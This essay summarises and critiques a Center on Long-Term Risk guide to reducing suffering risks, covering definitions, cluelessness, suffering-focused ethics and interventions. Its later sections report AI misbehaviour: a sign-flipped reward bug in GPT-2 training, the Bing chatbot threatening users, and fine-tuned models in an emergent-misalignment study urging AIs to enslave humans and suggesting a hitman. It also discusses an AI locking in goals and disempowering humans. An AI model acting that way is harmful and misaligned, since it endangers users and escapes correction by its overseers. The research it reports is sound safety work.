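# Anthony DiGiovanni's Beginner's Guide to Reducing S-Risks

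## What the guide is and what it means by s-risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The idea comes from people who want to improve the very long-term future and think that talk of human extinction overlooks the possibility that humanity, or the machines it builds, will survive, spread through space and create far more misery than Earth has ever held. On 5 September 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which surveys the reasons for working on these risks, how they might come about and how people might prevent them.

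The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research organisation that addresses "worst-case risks" from advanced AI in order to reduce s-risks, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). DiGiovanni works there and describes his job on his Effective Altruism Forum profile as "suffering-focused AI safety researcher". The guide also draws heavily on the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies practical ways to reduce s-risks and the ethical views that might give them more weight, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

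DiGiovanni writes for readers who already care about the long-term future but are new to s-risks. The guide is the last of three introductory texts on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) site. It opens with three premises that would justify prioritizing s-risks, then covers the classes of s-risk, their possible causes, and interventions. DiGiovanni does not put a probability on s-risks. He acknowledges in a footnote that the guide doesn't argue that they are highly probable, and in the summary he rates the worst of them as much less likely than human extinction. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made a stronger claim in an earlier CLR text, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They argued that each scenario may be improbable, but the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. They gave no figures either, and the combined probability can't be worked out without figures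 for the individual scenarios.

### The definition and the dispute over it

DiGiovanni follows Althaus and Gloor in defining s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The guide's first footnote explains that "significant" means significant relative to "expected action-relevant suffering in the future". "Expected" means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. "Action-relevant" limits the sum to suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over, so it excludes any amount of suffering in a galaxy that nobody from Earth can ever influence.

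Under the guide's definition, an event could cause far more suffering than Earth's entire history and still be too small to be an s-risk. As an invented example, suppose that Earth's history so far contains 10¹⁵ units of suffering, and that the future has one chance in a thousand of containing 10³⁰ units and will otherwise contain very little. Expected future suffering is then about 10²⁷ units. An event that adds 10²⁰ units would cause a hundred thousand times as much suffering as Earth has contained so far, but that is only a ten-millionth of the expected future total.

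It would have qualified under the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) older definition. Althaus and Gloor originally wrote of suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel used almost the same words in his 2017 talk *S-risks*, which is on CLR's site, and added that the suffering must be severe.

Carl Shulman, who has written on digital minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, criticised the older wording in *Longtermism which doesn't care about extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman imagined a civilisation that uses most of the stars within its reach and in which one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. The headaches could add up to more suffering than in all of Earth's past, so this near-utopia would count as an s-risk, as would a universe in which everyone is tortured all the time. Shulman argued that the term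 "existential risk" avoids this problem because Bostrom defined it as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He said nobody uses it for a delay of a few minutes in settling space, or for ending up with one star system fewer out of 10²⁰.

Another participant accepted the criticism but replied that "existential risk" is just as frustratingly broad. It covers both human extinction and a permanent dystopia, which are morally very different to anyone who gives special weight to suffering. Althaus and Gloor had already made that complaint about Bostrom's definition in 2016.

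The reply is fair but leaves Shulman's objection unanswered. The new definition answers most of it, because CLR's current wording is close to what Shulman had asked for, a term reserved for harms that are large relative to the possible or expected suffering. The headaches no longer qualify unless the future is expected to contain almost no suffering. Part of the objection still applies, because an s-risk need not make the future bad on the whole. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They call this an s-risk, and the example is still on CLR's page next to the new definition.

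One drawback of the relative measure is that whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on what people believe about unrelated events. In the example above, an event that adds 10²⁶ units makes up a tenth of the expected total and plausibly counts. If the chance of the future with 10³⁰ units then rises from one in a thousand to one in two, the same event makes up only a five-thousandth of the expected total and may no longer count. Near-certain catastrophes are also a problem, because the expected total already includes them and hardly rises when they happen. The definition works for them only if one compares the world in which the event happens with the world in which it does not.

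Both definitions remain in use. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, explains s-risks by comparison with past suffering on Earth, and includes futures that mix many horrible lives with fortunate ones. So two writers can agree on all the facts but disagree about whether something is an s-risk. DiGiovanni discusses only intense, involuntary suffering, but notes that the definition does not require the suffering to be involuntary.

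### Three classes

The guide sorts s-risks by how they arise, following *A typology of s-risks* (2018) by Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing a goal. The efficient way to reach the goal involves a great deal of suffering, and the people or machines in charge either do not care or will not accept a less efficient alternative. Agential s-risks involve suffering that is caused deliberately, while natural s-risks occur without any agent's intervention. The same kind of suffering can fall into different classes depending on its cause. For example, animal suffering on many planets would be natural if life arose there by itself, but incidental if humans carried the animals there.

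Baumann offers the examples in each class as informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. Others may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for scholars in the Middle Ages. Baumann also sketches many scenarios briefly, out of worry that a vivid one will seem more typical than it is.

DiGiovanni lists five possible sources of agential s-risks: malevolent rulers, the urge for retribution, AI training that happens to favour a preference for harming others, conflict between AI systems, and near misses, in which an AI almost acquires the intended values but a small error turns it towards causing suffering. DiGiovanni writes that most of these have some precedent.

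### Suffering as a by-product

The main precedent for the incidental class is factory farming. DiGiovanni calls its rise a discrete event that plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Since 1970, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat, and by 2020 the figure had reached about 70 billion. These figures count deaths and exclude fish, so they measure suffering only roughly. The suffering is incidental in that hardly anyone wanted it. People wanted cheap meat, technology made it possible to supply, and miserable conditions turned out to be the most economical way to produce it.

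Baumann does not consider factory farming an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming is also a single case, so it is not evidence of how often new technology leads to such results. DiGiovanni grants that cultivated meat may end the demand for animal products, and cites long-run improvements in human health and life satisfaction. The comparison supports the limited claim that growing wealth and technical skill do not by themselves protect beings whom the powerful disregard.

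DiGiovanni describes three ways in which something similar could happen on a far larger scale.

A civilisation that spans galaxies would need enormous amounts of computation, and some of the programs doing the work might be minds that can suffer. DiGiovanni argues that slaveholders, corporal punishment aside, mostly permitted suffering because they gave their victims no moral consideration, not because they wanted it for its own sake. Future rulers could treat digital minds the same way, and AI could then lock in the values that allow it. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default if engineers can easily build digital workers that feel little or no pain, but if they cannot, some of those in power will have too little reason to make the effort. Baumann is pessimistic partly because evolution uses pain, which suggests that learning may be more efficient with negative signals as well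 as positive ones. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that indifferent processes of this kind might also create happy minds, but they think the harm is more likely to outweigh the benefit for anyone who gives preventing suffering at least somewhat more weight than creating happiness. They add that arguably fewer arrangements of matter amount to something people would value highly than to strong suffering or something else seriously bad, so bad outcomes would be more likely to arise by accident.

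DiGiovanni argues that detailed simulations run for research could produce suffering. Civilisations with difficult goals want to understand the universe and forecast what others in it will do, and more detailed simulations give better forecasts. At some level of detail, however, the simulated creatures might be sentient. A civilisation that wanted to know what alien societies are like, to avoid harmful encounters with them, might simulate the evolution of many kinds of life, including generations of animals starving and being eaten. The researchers would have a reason not to step in, because relieving the suffering would make the simulation less faithful. They might also not want to make the effort. The argument is weakest in assuming that the simulations would need this much detail. If a crude model of an alien society predicts its behaviour well enough, nobody needs to simulate the nervous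 systems of its ancestors.

Baumann adds entertainment, which DiGiovanni leaves out. Crowds once watched gladiators and public executions, and many people now enjoy violent games and films. These games and films have no victims as long as the characters are fictional, but they would if the characters could feel.

The last case is wildlife on other planets. Settlers might make a planet habitable and stock it with animals, or send simple organisms to seed lifeless worlds, a practice called directed panspermia. If nobody then protected the animals that evolved there from hunger, disease and predators, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. DiGiovanni concedes that the incentive may be weak, since a civilisation that wants more minds could create digital ones more efficiently. But many people value untouched nature for its own sake. Digital minds would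 not satisfy them, and they might accept the suffering in order to spread life.

The digital worker and simulation scenarios contain victims only if software can suffer, an assumption the wildlife scenario doesn't need. DiGiovanni says only that digital minds might be able to suffer, depending on how they are built, "according to some theories of consciousness". He calls this position philosophically controversial and leaves the question to the literature on consciousness. That is reasonable in an introduction, but much of the incidental class therefore depends on a premise that the guide does not defend.

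### Suffering that nobody causes

Natural s-risks concern beings elsewhere in the reachable universe who lack advanced technology, and so have no medicine or secure food supply. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could sustain life. DiGiovanni points out that these planets could have sentient animals even though we see no alien civilisations.

Such suffering counts as a risk because somebody might one day be able to relieve it and fail to do so. DiGiovanni takes the possible reasons from the way humans treat wild animals now:

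- They may not care. DiGiovanni is very unsure how attitudes will develop. People may go on thinking that they bear no responsibility for harm they did not cause. Or they may discount wild animals' suffering mainly because they cannot do anything about it, in which case concern should grow along with the power to help.
- They may care somewhat and still put other things first, such as building up their own civilisation or leaving nature undisturbed. DiGiovanni finds this plausible unless those with at least moderate concern for extraterrestrial suffering gain enough influence.
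- They may fear making matters worse. This should become less of an obstacle as AI improves forecasting.

Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other two classes. Nobody has observed alien life, and Baumann sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni's remark about unseen animals shows that such suffering is possible, but not that it is common. Humans could help animals on distant planets only by settling space, which would also enable humans to cause incidental and agential s-risks. DiGiovanni therefore prefers making future settlers more willing to help over making settlement more likely.

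### The guide and CLR's own research

The guide covers much more ground than the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, concentrated on how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, while the guide also covers wildlife, extraterrestrials, political institutions and moral advocacy. CLR has since narrowed its work further. As of November 2026, its *Research* page lists two agendas that cover most of its current work. One studies model personas, the bundles of traits that shape how a language model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The other develops safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. DiGiovanni wrote the SPI agenda and its plans for 2027. A smaller strand, which CLR calls strategic readiness, examines when an intervention would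 reduce s-risks and when it might increase them.

The guide's closing section, "Next steps", advises newcomers to give money to CLR or the Center for Reducing Suffering, or to read up on the research fields and ask either organisation for career advice. When CLR announced the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for reading lists, research topics or agendas, and concrete opportunities to get involved. CLR has since published both of its current agendas and, for potential collaborators, a separate list of research ideas on personas.

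## Deciding whether s-risks should come first

DiGiovanni's case for giving s-risks priority rests on three premises: that people can and should influence the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities in doing so, and that the best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst outcomes. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, set out the same three premises and found each plausible but open to challenge. He treats them as matters of degree, so someone who accepts a moderate version of each has reason to give s-risks some priority without abandoning other causes.

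### Influencing the long-term future

The moral part of the first premise is fairly simple. If suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and far more beings will live in the future than are alive now, then most of what an altruist might affect lies ahead. The practical part is harder because nobody can trace an action's consequences over thousands of years. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, meaning that we can't tell whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. Baumann adds that later generations can undo most of what people do now, and that their number dilutes anyone's influence, perhaps enough to cancel out the astronomical stakes. He still thinks people today plausibly have more influence than this suggests, because they can affect all later generations and can't be affected by them.

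DiGiovanni offers two answers to cluelessness. One is to aim at persistent states, which last for a very long time once the world enters them. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, and one is much more prone to s-risks. Anyone trying to make the safer state more likely has to forecast only the years until the world settles, not the millennia afterwards. DiGiovanni thinks AI could bring about a persistent state. An AI with fixed goals judges every plan by those goals, including plans to change them, so it will usually try to keep them. If one AI defeated its rivals and stopped humans from interfering, its goals could determine how civilisation uses its resources from then on.

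To show that this might happen soon enough to matter, DiGiovanni cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Their median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2059. That estimate is now out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All the forecasters who wrote it thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If AI advances this quickly, altruists have a shorter period to forecast but also less time to find out which persistent states are dangerous.

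The guide's other answer is to equip later generations, who will know more about the s-risks they face. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. The new forecasts weaken this strategy most, because if an AI locks in its goals within a few years, the people who need the norms are already adults.

### The argument from unawareness

In 2025 DiGiovanni rejected both answers in a sequence of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essays are about unawareness, which means having conceived of many possible consequences only crudely or not at all. He argues that people can name persistent states such as "benevolent humans settle space" or "an AI that has disempowered humans settles space", but each label covers so many different worlds that nobody can say how much better one is than the other. He also argues that nobody can push towards one state without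 changing the chances of the others.

DiGiovanni gives the example of an intervention that makes a benevolent future 10 percentage points more likely and a malevolent future 1 point more likely, both at the expense of a future under a rogue AI. The intervention does harm on balance if the loss in value from the rogue AI future to the malevolent one is more than ten times the gain from the rogue AI future to the benevolent one. DiGiovanni thinks our estimates of these values are too imprecise to rule this out.

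Equipping later generations has a similar problem. Advocacy and movement-building affect who gains power and how AI develops, in ways the advocates do not foresee. Even saving money for later could lead others to do the same and leave an urgent project without funds. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these side effects sound like nitpicks, but thinks people dismiss them because they give intended consequences too much weight. In 2026 a critic objected that building capacity is valuable because it lets people act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replied that this does not help if side effects on lock-in are likely to outweigh the benefit.

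In June 2026 DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument and invited critiques. It concerns preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of consequences, one that takes in everybody's welfare across the cosmos. It has three premises:

- The normative premise is that such a preference for action A over action B needs more than a good rule of thumb. One must have reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
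- The conceptual premise is that someone with a sufficiently coarse picture of the consequences has no reason to expect the idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. A precise estimate would be arbitrary, and so would a forced "best guess".
- The empirical premise is that our picture of any two actions' consequences really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni does not conclude that the options are equally good. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces ordinary expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is a range rather than a single number. Suppose, with invented figures, that action A's advantage over action B lies anywhere between −300 and +500, depending on how one fills in the unknowns. Adding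 a certain benefit of 1 to A changes the range to −299 to +501, which still doesn't show which action is better. If the two had been equally good, the extra 1 would have made A better. This is why DiGiovanni rejects the advice to ignore the unknowns and act on the little one does understand.

A common reply is that unknown harms and benefits cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that when people discover a new consideration, they learn something about those still undiscovered, so they have no reason to expect an exact balance. A commenter saw this as good news because people could then adjust their estimates in the direction of the discoveries. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in various directions and that their overall direction is unclear.

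The Effective Altruism Forum then held a competition for critiques, with DiGiovanni as one of the judges. One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, questions the empirical premise, arguing that nobody can say where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. It rejects the radical claim that people are clueless in every situation, and appeals to contrived cases. DiGiovanni considers understanding too coarse once the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He grants that he would probably not be clueless in one critic's example of someone trapped in a box, but cannot think of a real case like it. This concession gives little support to s-risk work, which depends on some of the most distant and least familiar consequences anyone tries to predict.

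Another entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, starts from the idealised self. If the verdict of a better-informed evaluator is what counts, one might be able to infer it without surveying the consequences. Philosophers have similarly objected that treating options as incomparable violates plausible principles about deferring to better-informed judges. DiGiovanni answers that we learn nothing from these principles about the expected consequences themselves. That answer persuades only someone who already accepts the normative premise, that nothing but a comparison of expected consequences can justify an impartial preference.

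Part of the evidence for the empirical premise is a record of altruists finding considerations that reversed their verdicts. In *AMA*, a July 2026 question session, someone asked DiGiovanni for the clearest case. He suggested campaigns against eating beef, which may lead people to switch to chicken, and a kilogram of chicken involves many more animals. The questioner had known about this problem for years and thought that altruists had misjudged known risks rather than overlooked unknown ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had often been only crudely aware of such risks. Including these cases makes the record longer but weaker as evidence, because almost any bad estimate can then count as a case of unawareness.

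The competition entry *A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses the pragmatic response that if no action is better than any other, one might as well assume the argument is wrong. It finds some of DiGiovanni's objections to this response convincing. For example, honesty and compassion can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences, so there is something to lose by carrying on as before.

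Sylvester Kollin and colleagues instead proposed, in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the others. Someone who donates to prevent malaria cannot foresee the effects over the next million years but can be confident of saving lives now. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this but objects that the verdict depends on how one divides up the consequences. Even if bracketing works, DiGiovanni thinks it arguably favours causes with near-term benefits, so it would give altruists a reason to act but not a reason to put s-risks first.

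The argument has already affected the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, having become convinced that people are clueless about whether work on s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. According to the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), the other researchers on CLR's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the board and the remaining staff had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that the low probability of s-risks makes it hard to find robust ways of reducing them, but thought the work should continue. DiGiovanni works on both cluelessness and CLR's agenda for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

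Unawareness undermines the case for preventing extinction in the same way as the case for reducing s-risks, so it is no reason to prefer another long-term cause. But anyone who accepts all three of DiGiovanni's 2026 premises has to give up the guide's first premise and therefore the impartial case for putting s-risks first.

### Giving priority to suffering

Readers who still think they can influence the long-term future must decide what to aim for. DiGiovanni describes several moral views that favour preventing suffering but differ in what they permit.

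On lexical views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. An act that does not increase such suffering on net is always better than one that does. On weighted views, happiness can make up for suffering, but it takes a large amount of happiness to do so. DiGiovanni imagines an action that leads to one more experience of kidney stones and a thousand more experiences of falling in love. If one person finds the action acceptable and another does not, the second person's ethics are more suffering-focused.

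According to the Asymmetry, creating someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone with a happy life is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view may care just as much about making existing people happier as about relieving their pain. But on this view, the happiness of new beings is no reason to accept the creation of miserable ones, so Baumann thinks the Asymmetry, combined with concern for the long-term future, could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks.

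Classical utilitarians disagree with all of this. They count happiness and suffering equally, so enough happiness can outweigh any torment, and a large flourishing civilisation would be enormously valuable. They would put s-risks ahead of extinction risks only if s-risks were likely enough or easy enough to prevent. In 2021 DiGiovanni objected that such views lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. Classical utilitarians must consider a world of very happy people and no suffering worse than one where a larger number of people do nothing but suffer, if the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

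Weighted views do not avoid this conclusion. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, a hundred times as many barely good lives can still outweigh it. Lexical views avoid the conclusion, but they need a line between pains that happiness can outweigh and pains it cannot, and two pains on either side of the line may hardly differ. DiGiovanni replies that this kind of step-by-step reasoning is suspect for independent reasons, because when applied to gambles it leads people to stake everything on tiny chances of huge rewards.

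Since every view has such drawbacks, DiGiovanni also argues from moral uncertainty. People unsure which view is right might choose what looks good on many of them. Severe suffering is bad on most views, but they differ on what is good, so reducing s-risks could be the best choice even for someone who would not put it first on their own view. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who agree that s-risks are bad can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid them. A classical utilitarian, for example, may think that the same money would do far more good if spent on preventing extinction. Baumann also notes that suffering is arguably not the only thing people agree about.

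William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, draws the opposite lesson from moral uncertainty. If humanity survives, it can reflect on its values and correct today's mistakes, and extinction would end that option. DiGiovanni replies that humanity could survive and still be unable to correct its mistakes. If people settle space before they have reflected, the distances between civilisations may prevent them from coordinating on what they later learn. If AI permanently disempowers humans, they may survive with no influence. The option is valuable only in futures where people can still act on their conclusions, so the strength of MacAskill's argument depends on how likely those futures are.

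Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made a broader case in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They expect our descendants to have roughly the values people today would hold after reflection, and the technology to realise them. For readers who prioritise suffering, they add that other beings might settle space and treat its inhabitants worse, and that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

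In his 2021 reply, DiGiovanni accepted that preventing extinction is probably good for those who weigh happiness and suffering equally. He argued that suffering-focused views are reasonable and that other people give them too little credence. He also argued that a good future may require many conditions to hold at once, so that the failure of only some would make it bad. He thought it too unlikely that our descendants, if they tried to rescue others in space, would relieve more suffering than they caused, but he called the question crucial and in need of more research. He firmly rejected trying to increase extinction risk, because doing so would discredit the cause, be uncooperative toward people with other values, and might also cause other catastrophes.

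Someone who rejects suffering-focused ethics might still accept the second premise for practical reasons. Few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open, though DiGiovanni notes that people with other motives already do some of the relevant work, such as reducing political polarisation. Making AI reliably do what its users intend is very hard, but preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of that problem.

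### Concentrating on the worst outcomes

The third premise concerns whether to work towards a future without suffering or to prevent the worst futures and accept an ordinary one. DiGiovanni favours preventing the worst for two reasons. If no s-risk occurs, later generations will probably abolish most severe suffering anyway, as they become richer and more capable and extend their concern to more beings. The universe also seems to contain far less suffering now than it could, so there is much more room for things to get worse than to get better.

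Baumann uses a model with three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one in which an s-risk has occurred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they contain 0, 1 and 1,000 units of suffering. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one prevents 0.001 × 999, or about 1 unit in expectation. Moving a full percentage point from the middle future to the one without severe suffering prevents 0.01 × 1, or 0.01 units. In this example, work on the worst case prevents about 100 times as much suffering, although it shifts only a tenth as much probability.

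The ranking reverses if the achievable shift away from the worst case falls below about 0.001 percentage points, because 0.00001 × 999 is just under 0.01. This could happen because nobody knows how to prevent the worst case, or because the worst case is already very improbable. If its chance is below one in 100,000, eliminating it achieves less than the one-point shift towards a future without suffering. The ranking therefore depends on tractability and likelihood, which the guide doesn't quantify.

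S-risks may be unlikely, since no one has direct evidence of them and few agents want suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that most intelligent beings will shape the future towards goals other than suffering, and Baumann observes that many people try to do good while hardly anyone apart from malevolent actors wants to do harm. DiGiovanni replies that powerful agents can cause suffering without wanting it, as with factory farming. That answers the objection for incidental s-risks but not for agential ones. Even indifferent agents would cause an s-risk only where suffering is an efficient way to get something they want, and nobody knows how often that will be true of future technology.

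Raising the stakes in the example makes low probabilities matter less. If the worst future contains a million units instead of 1,000, preventing it is the better choice even if we can lower its probability by only slightly more than one in 100 million. With large enough stakes, almost any chance of preventing it would be enough, but some decision theorists consider it irrational to let tiny probabilities dominate a choice in this way. DiGiovanni thinks s-risks may be too probable for that objection to apply. Baumann is more cautious and supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on worst cases, because much future suffering may occur in average or moderately bad futures.

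## Choosing an intervention and checking whether it could backfire

DiGiovanni borrows a two-part test from MacAskill for choosing an intervention. First, the intervention should remove some precondition for s-risks that depends on what people do now, so preventing something that would never have happened doesn't count. Second, the change should last, which rules out a reform that the next government can repeal. DiGiovanni thinks that shaping AI and our descendants' values could plausibly pass both parts.

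An intervention that passes the test has a lasting effect, but that effect could be bad. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025), DiGiovanni describes a distinction, credited to Anni Leskelä, that helps with this problem. An intervention aims to change some target variable, such as the chance that AI disempowers humanity. It has outcome robustness if moving that variable in the intended direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it actually moves the variable that way without changing other things enough to outweigh the benefit.

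AI safety work can fail in its outcome or its implementation. The outcome is in doubt because nobody knows whether space settlement would go better under humans than under a misaligned AI. The implementation is in doubt because the work could make AI companies complacent, and so make an AI takeover more likely. Or it could prevent a takeover but increase the risk of a great-power war with new weapons of mass destruction.

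The guide also compares targeted work, which blocks one route to s-risks, with broad work on factors common to many routes. A targeted intervention changes only a few things, which people can understand fairly well, so DiGiovanni expects it to backfire less often. But it relies on a particular scenario for the future, and overlooking one factor can make that scenario wrong. Broad work depends less on any one scenario, though it changes far more things at once. DiGiovanni treats the distinction as a spectrum and doesn't say which end is better.

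### Alignment and near misses

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It might reduce s-risks because an AI outside human control would probably use every resource it could reach for its own goals, and might run vast numbers of suffering computations in the process. It might also be especially willing to start destructive conflicts. If humans stayed in control, they would have more time to work out how to settle space without causing great suffering.

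DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Even if alignment succeeds completely, people with ordinary human values may allow digital minds to suffer, and an AI that shares those values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without making sure those lives go well. Successful alignment could also give a malevolent ruler reliable control over a powerful technology. A third danger is a near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds.

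According to the near-miss argument, most possible AI goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose training goes badly wrong will probably be indifferent to it. It may cause suffering as a side effect but has no reason to seek it. To make an AI prevent suffering, designers must teach it to recognise suffering and give it great weight in decisions. A single error about whether suffering is good or bad could then make the AI pursue suffering. An AI with a flawed idea of happiness could also end up creating as many miserable minds as it can.

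OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a harmless error of this kind. The company was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a positive tone. Human labellers chose the best of several samples, and the training rewarded the model for writing what they preferred. A separate penalty kept its output close to natural language. Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model wrote fluently in a negative tone. OpenAI had told the labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

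The model learned from the labellers' ratings exactly what they disliked, and the bug trained it to produce that. A model that had learned nothing about their preferences could not have produced such reliably bad text. But the fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, and GPT-2 could not resist correction. A near miss could become an s-risk only if nobody noticed the error before the AI was too powerful to stop. OpenAI suggested letting any labeller halt the training, much as Toyota lets workers stop a production line.

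As an invented example, suppose a research programme makes an indifferent AI 10 percentage points less likely and a near miss 0.1 points more likely, and that a fully aligned AI causes no suffering. The programme increases expected suffering if a near miss is more than 100 times as bad as an indifferent AI. Nobody has a good estimate of that ratio. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to work on AI designs that make near misses less likely, rather than on alignment in general.

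### Malevolent and vengeful people

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who score very high on the "Dark Tetrad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, so DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power. If such a person became a ruler and had advanced technology, they might never lose power. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who had an aligned AI and could become immortal by uploading his mind to a computer.

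Althaus and Baumann's historical evidence is mostly about dictators. They admit that historians may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability and extremist ideologies may explain atrocities better than the leader's character does. They reply that character still matters in autocracies, because some autocratic leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, had relatively beneficial policies. This comparison is biased in the same way, since people judge these leaders' characters partly by what they did.

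Keeping sadists out of power is good on almost any moral view, but it is hard to implement. Althaus and Baumann would like tests of malevolence that candidates for high office cannot cheat, perhaps based on reports from former colleagues or on brain scans. The most dangerous people have good impulse control and rarely end up in prison or therapy, where psychologists could study them. A government could also use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Similarly, if genetic selection against malevolent traits became available, which Althaus and Baumann discuss as a future possibility, a regime might select against rebelliousness and call it an "antisocial tendency".

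The guide's remedies do not require diagnosing anyone's personality. AI laboratories can protect their systems against hackers and set up internal checks and balances so that no individual gains unchecked control. Stable democracies make it harder for malevolent people to take power. These measures also restrain leaders who are merely reckless, so they are useful even if Althaus and Baumann are wrong about personality. But many people already work on them. Althaus and Baumann call the promotion of democracy "rather crowded", and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the area as only "sometimes recommended" because the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top-priority problems.

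People with ordinary personalities can also want others to suffer. Many think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this feeling. A dictator could act on it at enormous scale, especially if harsh punishment also displays their power. DiGiovanni points out that support for retribution appears throughout history, so it may well persist unless people argue against it. This complicates the guide's own test, because more deeply rooted support for retribution is more likely to last but less likely to change in response to today's arguments.

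### Malicious personas in AI

An AI might develop a preference for cruelty even if nobody wants it to. Malevolent traits presumably evolved in humans because they were sometimes advantageous, and AI training could select for them in the same way. A model can also learn vengefulness from human writing. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for threatening users.

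The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on this danger. CLR used to measure traits that might lead AI systems into harmful conflicts. It now tries to understand and steer how such traits arise, and its work has expanded to include motives for causing suffering outside conflict, such as sadism, spite and punitiveness. Unlike most alignment researchers, CLR also cares about how an AI fails. If an AI ends up misaligned, CLR would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious.

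A language model learns from human text which traits tend to go together in a persona. Training that strengthens one trait may therefore strengthen the traits associated with it, including in situations the training never covered. CLR hopes to use this where direct training is difficult. For example, it is hard to teach a model never to cheat when nobody can build cheat-proof tasks.

The best evidence that training generalises in this way comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, a study with CLR co-authors. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers always contained a security flaw and never mentioned it. They then asked it questions unrelated to code and had another model rate the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions, while the original never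 did. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The trained model said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for thoughts about AI, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The researchers conclude that the assistant's apparent intent may matter more than the code. Giving flawed code to someone who wants to study it is helpful, but slipping it to an unsuspecting user is what a malicious assistant would do.

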